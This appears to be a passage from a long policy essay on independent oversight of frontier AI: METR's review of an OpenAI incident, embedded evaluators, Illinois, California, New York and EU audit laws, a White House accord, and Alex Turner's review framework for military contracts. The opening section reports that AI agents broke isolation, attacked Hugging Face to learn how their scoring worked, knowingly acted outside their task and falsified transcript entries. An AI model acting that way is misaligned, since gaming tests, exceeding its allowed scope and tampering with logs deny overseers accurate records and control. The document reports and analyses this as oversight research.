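OpenAI also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models to analyse the material. METR could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for each set of data.

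METR concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get a passing score on their test, and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. That looks like a clear breach of the Model Spec's rule on scope, but METR had agreed to examine what the agents did and why, not whether they complied with OpenAI's rules.

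METR also estimated that the agents had falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts used as evidence. All the cases it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden cases. Anyone who plans to review military AI from its logs should store the logs where the system cannot change them.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An auditor can use the same test on any records a company has selected.

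The analysis was less reliable. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the work to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. According to METR, its AI assistants made errors that people took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR did not catch the assistants lying, but was not confident that it would have.

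### What METR could not establish

OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed to answer seven questions about it. OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they compromised its own systems after 13 July. The review excluded both, along with the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. METR therefore could not say whether the incident was part of a pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, which would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

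According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. A court can order a company to produce records, which METR could only request.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says it noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

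A government accident investigator has less reason than an invited auditor to worry about being invited back. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* made this comparison, asking for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. The commenter blamed OpenAI's terms and not METR, which seems fair because METR got far more from OpenAI than the public had and clearly explained the limits of its work.

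An investigator who leaves after six days also cannot check whether anyone has fixed the problem. METR has designed another of its reviews, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, to be repeated. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI, but METR needed their approval to disclose anything they had not already made public.

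### Evaluators with a desk in the building

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, so they can watch a model during training and speak to the people who build it.

Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole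 reports.

Anthropic has since come closer to its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

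OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what it was unable to do.

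These terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but says the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

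Evaluators also learn less from interviews when staff are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

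By early December, evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed contracts for pilots, at least two of which will end within months. No law requires either company to continue.

### Illinois and the audit it will require

Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits of frontier AI developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). To count as a frontier model, a system must have taken more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Only a handful of models exceed that now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law can also apply to developers based outside Illinois if people in the state can use their models.

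From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), so the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the law by the software reseller Carahsoft. A redacted report must be published within 30 days and also sent to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Victims cannot sue under the act.

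The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. As the law firm Akerman points out, the act does not let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. A developer could therefore pass more easily by promising less. For example, if its framework requires a full risk assessment every four months and it misses one, it could change the requirement to once a year and comply the next year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer would have to publish such a change, with a justification, within 30 days.

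The framework must also cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor in 2028 could probably use this requirement to examine a failure like the one at OpenAI, which happened before any release. Under the act, large developers must also let employees report problems anonymously, give the reporting employee monthly updates and send directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

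### California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an independent audit. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, so prosecutors could punish a company that broke its framework while claiming to follow it. They would first have to learn of the violation, perhaps from an employee, since SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no such protection.

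The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU. It places heavier duties on the most powerful models, and presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The EU's examiners are therefore more independent of the developer than those in Illinois, but the Illinois audit happens every year, while the Commission has to decide to use its power.

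| Law | What it checks | Who does the checking | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer follows its framework | An auditor the developer hires, then the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Frameworks, safety reports and incidents | State officials | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million |
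| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, testing and risk reduction | The Commission or experts it appoints | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times the largest single penalty in Illinois. The American fines are too small to change such a company's plans. A published report that the company had ignored its own safety rules might hurt it more than a fine, particularly if it was about to sell shares.

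### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or testing method.

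The administration's AI task force followed up by adopting a charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December officials met the companies and set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January.

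Journalists can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but they will find it harder to judge the auditor's quality because each company can define the job. OpenAI has already said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, though critics consider the assessments weaker than what Altman promised.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they review or depend on it financially, but the first evaluator it chose belongs to a company with which it has other business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, would evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's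 *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but the managers who run the joint business would have good reason to dislike a damaging report. METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment, so it depends on donors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators still need a workable business model.

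A developer can stop inviting an evaluator it finds too critical, even one that refuses its money. The Illinois audit has the same weakness, as do audits of company accounts. US law forbids the auditor of a listed company from selling that company most kinds of consulting, and a separate oversight board inspects the auditors.

Two California bills from 2025 would have regulated AI auditors more directly. AB 1405 would have required them to register with the state and meet standards of independence. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused, for as long as they stayed certified. That gives developers a reason to seek certification, but it also encourages the certifying bodies to compete by being lenient. A simpler solution would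 be for every large developer to pay into a state fund and for the state to choose the auditors.

### Does any of this reach classified military use?

Outside auditors can currently tell the public very little about how a military uses a model. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. If a developer also sells the underlying model to ordinary customers, it probably still has duties under the Act for that model. The Commission could then ask how the developer tested the model, but not how a military targeting team used it.

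The American state laws have a similar gap. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. In Illinois, the auditor compares a developer's conduct with its safety framework, and these frameworks deal mainly with dangers such as biological weapons, large cyber-attacks and loss of control over a model. Checking whether a customer has followed a usage policy is a separate task, and a state auditor would not normally have the security clearance to do it.

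Embedded evaluators have more access to a developer's models, but no more insight into how military customers use them. NDTV notes that METR cannot see customer data at Anthropic. Even if it could, it would learn little about classified work, because Anthropic cannot see that work either.

The accord's four layers are also internal to the companies. Of the eight suppliers that announced agreements in May for the Pentagon's classified networks, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the accord, but Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection have not.

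Audits of developers can still help the military indirectly. METR found that some agents knew an attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, and a copy of the same model on an isolated network might do the same. An officer has good reason to want that finding before connecting such agents to a targeting system. In GAO's survey of Pentagon AI projects, the Air Force said it knew too little about suppliers' models. The Pentagon could learn more by requiring each supplier to hand over its unredacted audit report with the model.

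## A detailed proposal for a review body inside an AI company

Outside auditors cannot yet see classified military work, so if an AI company wants to know whether its government contracts stay within its own limits, it has to check them itself. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind until June 2026, has written an unusually detailed plan for these checks. He drafted it for Google in March 2026 as 25 pages of contract language and procedure, and later published *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a version for any cloud and AI company.

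Turner (2026) writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers killed two people in January. He turned to military contracts in late February, when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. He and a few friends collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff on a petition asking Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed red lines like Anthropic's. Many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone, but they asked only for limits on surveillance of Americans because they thought that was more likely to succeed. Turner regrets that choice, and his framework protects foreigners too.

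Turner doubted that a petition would be enough. He hoped Dean would tell Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that he would resign over a bad deal. Turner wrote the framework so that Dean would have a specific answer if Pichai then asked what terms Dean could accept.

### The two standards

Standard 1 requires human control over each use of force. A company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable, accountable person forms an independent judgment about every engagement. The rule covers non-lethal force and police work as well as war, and applies even if the company supplies only one component. It allows automatic defences against weapons already in flight, but not automatic attacks on the launchers that fired them.

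Standard 2 forbids untargeted profiling. A customer may not use the company's AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people unless investigators have already identified each person, based on facts about that person. Bulk data includes data that an agency buys from a broker. A judge must approve the analysis of Americans and of anyone on US soil. The rules are looser abroad, and in a war zone a military may use the AI to identify previously unknown people. But a human must find independent evidence before anyone the AI flags becomes the subject of sustained analysis.

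Turner wrote about profiling because surveillance, strictly speaking, means collecting data, and he was more worried about what a model could infer from data an agency already holds. He also tried to avoid weaknesses that lawyers had found in Anthropic's limits, and he expected Google's cloud division to use any loophole he left.

Standard 1 still sets no minimum time for checking a target. Turner did not want a company to dictate procedures to the military, so reviewers would weigh, case by case, the number of recommendations per officer, the time for each decision and the quality of the information. They would have to record which criteria they applied and could not rely on average review time alone.

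### Who would do the reviewing

The review body has seven members. At least four come from AI research or development, two from teams that serve public-sector customers, and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict. Members spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews, and at least four full-time staff support them. Two or three members have top-secret clearance. Turner wanted most members not to have clearance, so that secrecy rules would not constrain the whole body.

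The company's chief scientist appoints the members. Turner based the design on that person because his plan depended on Dean anyway. He gave the public-sector teams two seats to reduce their opposition, and required those members to withdraw only from reviews of their own teams' contracts.

### Where the models may run

Any work under either standard would have to run in the company's own cloud, or on a customer's servers with a permanent connection to the company. An air-gapped customer, whose use the company cannot monitor, could get only models for narrow jobs such as translation or predicting when equipment will need repair. Before delivery, researchers would try to remove the model's other abilities, for instance through unlearning, which means training a model to lose a skill. The licence would expire after 12 months.

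Turner accepts that a customer might restore the missing abilities. His test is whether restoring them would be more trouble than getting a general-purpose model elsewhere. Because the Pentagon has eight suppliers on its classified networks, a stripped-down model could easily pass that test, but removing the abilities would also do little to limit what the Pentagon could do overall.

### A targeting contract, step by step

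Suppose a US military command wants to use a company's model to rank targets, in a classified cloud that the company's cleared staff run. The system would send three officers a total of 3,600 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, or one every 36 seconds for each officer. A researcher on the review body decides that the contract may fall under Standard 1, so the body must review it before anyone signs. (The company could sign a translation contract at once, and the body would review it within 15 business days.) The dates in this invented case count every weekday as a business day.

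| Date in 2027 | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The body confirms that it has all the documents | No limit |
| 15 March | It issues a written hold, to find out how officers would reject a recommendation | Ten business days |
| 29 March | It finds the contract non-compliant by 5–0; both public-sector members have withdrawn | Ten more business days |
| 31 March | The chief scientist receives the finding | Two business days |
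| 2 April | The chief scientist refers it to the chief executive | Two business days |
| 9 April | The chief executive gives written reasons for proceeding, and the company signs | 30 days for the reasons, but signing has to wait for them |
| 16 April | All five members maintain their finding | No limit |
| 30 April | A committee of the board of directors receives the finding, the reasons and the reply | Ten business days |
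| Early 2028 | AI staff see the override in the annual count | Once a year |

Turner describes the delay as capped at ten days, but the hold doubles that. In this example, the company signs 29 business days after the body has all the documents. The body also decides which documents it needs, so the wait could begin well before 1 March. However, if the body misses its deadline without issuing a hold or a finding, the company may sign. Turner modelled the quick reports to executives on a US whistleblower law for intelligence agencies because he did not want a violation to continue while people deliberated.

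The directors hear about the dispute three weeks after the company has signed, and they do not have to act. Turner included this step partly to have something to concede in negotiations.

The voting rules also have a flaw, because the number of votes required stays the same when fewer members can vote. A finding reaches the directors if five of the seven members maintain it under Standard 1, or six under Standard 2. In the example, only five members remained, so a single dissenter would have kept the dispute from the directors. If the contract had involved profiling, which falls under Standard 2, even a unanimous vote would have been one short. Turner could fix this by requiring a share of the members eligible to vote.

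The annual count shows AI staff how many findings executives overrode, whether the chief scientist or the chief executive did so, and whether the reviewers still disagreed. It omits the customer's name and both sides' reasons. An engineer assigned to a project can learn more by asking the body for the project's status. If the chief executive had authorised the project even though it failed Standard 1, she would learn both facts within ten business days. The company could not then require her to keep working on it. The right to stop working on a project may restrain executives more than the count does, because a project slows down if its engineers leave.

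### The power over monitoring tools

The chief executive can ignore the reviewers' advice on a contract but cannot remove or weaken the monitoring tools without their approval. The tools include usage records, software that flags suspicious requests, and the technical ability to suspend a customer's access. If the command in the example found the usage records intrusive and asked the company to switch them off, the review body could refuse. Turner made this power binding because the other checks depend on knowing how customers use the model.

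The chief scientist and chief executive, not the reviewers, decide whether to suspend a customer, and they can choose a narrower restriction if a full suspension would endanger people. The company must be able to cut off a customer within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

Turner says control over monitoring is the body's only binding power, but its members also share control over retiring the standards. If Congress passed equally strong laws, the company could drop a standard only if the chief scientist and at least five members agreed.

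Management can change or dissolve the body, but it has to give all AI staff 30 days' notice, explain why and disclose any unresolved findings. The same notice applies to cutting the body's budget, restricting its access or leaving a seat empty for more than 30 days. If most members believe management has undermined their work, and management does not fix this within 15 days, the members tell the staff within another 24 hours. Turner wanted to prevent a repeat of 2025, when Google quietly removed its weapons pledge.

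These rules would catch the kind of neglect that the Pentagon's Responsible AI council suffered, with its unfilled posts and missed meetings. But they would only delay a determined management, which after 30 days could also abolish the reviewers' control over monitoring, leaving staff able only to protest or leave.

### An executive who appoints the reviewers

There appears to be no published point-by-point critique of the framework, but Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time, had already rejected the general idea. In a passage Turner quotes, Hassabis told his biographer that he would expect such a board to fail at the decisive moment. He also thought that limits set years in advance would probably be in the wrong places. He preferred to earn Google's trust and have a say when a safety problem arose.

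Turner answers that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. The record of company boards partly supports him. Axon's ethics board voted against the Taser drone, and the company announced a bigger version anyway, so the reviewers were willing to object but lacked the power to stop the company. However, Turner's answer also applies to his own design, because an executive chooses the reviewers and can overrule them.

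The framework requires people to keep trusting the chief scientist after the body is appointed, although Turner says they need to do so only until then. The chief scientist can remove a member at any time by giving the other members a written explanation, and fills seats as terms end. Two of the first seven terms end after one year and two more after the second. A new chief scientist who disliked the reviewers could therefore replace a majority within two years without removing anyone, and three sympathetic members would be enough to keep any finding from the directors.

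Under Turner's plan, if the chief scientist left, the review body's chair would take over the powers to appoint members and consider findings, and could name a new chair. This would have mattered almost immediately at Google. Dean left in August 2026 to start his own company, and Hassabis gave up running DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. The framework does not specify whether a new chief scientist would take back the powers, so a dispute could arise just after the reviewers had lost their sponsor.

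It would be safer if the directors appointed some of the members, or had to consent before anyone removed one. Executives might resist, but then the chief scientist would not choose everyone who judges the chief scientist's decisions.

### Who learns what the reviewers found

A company lawyer attends every meeting but has no vote. Turner argues that the lawyer's presence makes the discussions and findings legally privileged, so people suing the company cannot obtain them, while the company can still show them to a court as proof of care. Privilege would make executives less afraid of written findings.

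However, under American law a conversation with a lawyer present is privileged only if the people involved are seeking legal advice, and much of this body's work would concern engineering and ethics. Courts also tend to stop a company from revealing the findings that help it while hiding others on the same subject. If the privilege did hold, a family harmed by a bad targeting system could not use the reviewers' warning in court. As another reason to document the company's care, Turner cited the Fourth Circuit's March 2026 ruling, which affirmed a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI, but the same court threw out the verdict in August after a Supreme Court decision in another case.

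The annual count goes only to AI staff, and Turner's own campaign suggests that staff pressure has limited effect. In April, about 600 people signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified contracts. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, which relays a Business Insider report, notes that Google has almost 195,000 employees, so roughly 0.3 per cent signed. Google went ahead with the deal. Turner had also concluded that the company would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, because it depends on a much smaller number of people who are hard to replace. The count would help mainly if it led some of those people to object.

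It might also leak. Turner marked the February petition as not public, and The New York Times reported on it anyway. Executives who expected a leak might override fewer findings, or might prefer reviewers who found fewer problems. Publishing the count would be more reliable than waiting for a leak and would not reveal any more about individual contracts.

### Judging a contract from a summary

On a classified contract, the cleared members read the details and give the others an unclassified summary of their reasoning. If two of the five voters in the targeting example had clearance, the other three would be judging a design they had never seen. If they distrusted the summary, a majority could have another cleared reviewer, from outside the company if necessary, write a second one. A second summary would help if the first reviewers were careless or biased, but not if the decisive fact were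 secret. For example, the rate of 36 seconds per target might be classified, and without it the uncleared members could hardly judge whether officers had time to think.

Under US rules, classified information remains classified when someone puts it into new words, so a member who explained a finding too fully could face prosecution. Turner argues that the government has no authority to classify the members' assessments because they are the company's own work, which is too optimistic. He does recognise the danger, and would give the member an outside lawyer and suspend the duty to report if that lawyer confirmed a real legal risk. A bare verdict of "non-compliant" would probably be safe to pass on, but the other members would have to take it on trust when they voted.

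The framework does better at showing how big the problem is. Each year, staff would learn how many reviews lacked a full assessment because of secrecy. If the number were high, they would know not to read too much into a low count of violations.

### If the government refuses

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms. In January it had told its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Under the framework, a company facing such a demand would insist on seeing the legal opinions behind the intended uses, and would decline any use that failed its standards. It would also refuse any contract whose secrecy rules prevented it from monitoring the model. Targeting work could still run in a classified cloud operated by company staff with security clearances, but the Pentagon would have to accept that the company could monitor and suspend its use of the model.

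The essay *Aligning Anthropic* gives the military's side of a similar dispute over Anthropic's limits. It argues that the Pentagon needs limits that are as unambiguous as possible and cannot leave operational control with someone else. The objection applies at least as strongly to Turner's limits, because an officer could not easily predict how seven reviewers would weigh a list of factors.

Even an agreed limit might be hard to enforce. According to a Lawfare analysis of the Anthropic dispute, many of these agreements reportedly fall outside the government's main procurement rules, so the parties have to negotiate their own safeguards and ways of settling disputes. A company that adopted the framework would need to write its audit and suspension rights into each agreement, since it could not assume that standard terms would protect them.

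Turner replies that Google could have walked away. He accepts that Elon Musk's company xAI would still have supplied the Pentagon, but thinks Google might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. Refusing would have kept Google's model out of uses the company could not check, but it might not have changed what the military did.

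Customers with less bargaining power are more likely to accept the terms. The published framework also covers city police forces and foreign governments, which might accept monitoring to get a model they want. Turner has asked how the framework could inform legislation, which could bind every supplier.

### What became of the proposal

Almost everything known about what happened to the framework inside Google comes from Turner, who warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. He says that he proposed to Dean over lunch on 17 March that Dean lead the review body, but that Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April he wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate the framework.

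In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says junior staff gave the proposal an initial review but the senior employees never replied with an assessment. In the longer account, the junior staff seemed enthusiastic and told him an answer would take months. He also says an expert on the law of military AI called the framework "actually pretty good" but does not name them, so outsiders cannot assess the praise.

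News of Google's classified deal came out in late April. Google agreed that it could not veto lawful uses, and Turner considers the contract's language on surveillance and autonomous weapons non-binding. He left the company on 9 June, without another job, and published his account in July.

A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3. This is compatible with his account of the junior staff but does not explain why nobody gave him a decision. Google does not appear to have explained publicly why it did not adopt the framework. In May it said it still supported the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

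Google has an internal review that can stop some projects. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg, in a report that Turner quotes, found records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Reviewers can recognise a drone swarm as a weapon before Google builds it, but Turner argues that they cannot weigh the harms of a general-purpose model when the customer never discloses how it will use it.

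Others have since left over the same issue. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October in protest at DeepMind's military contracts. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that more staff had left or were preparing to leave. There is no public sign that Google or any other company has adopted Turner's framework.
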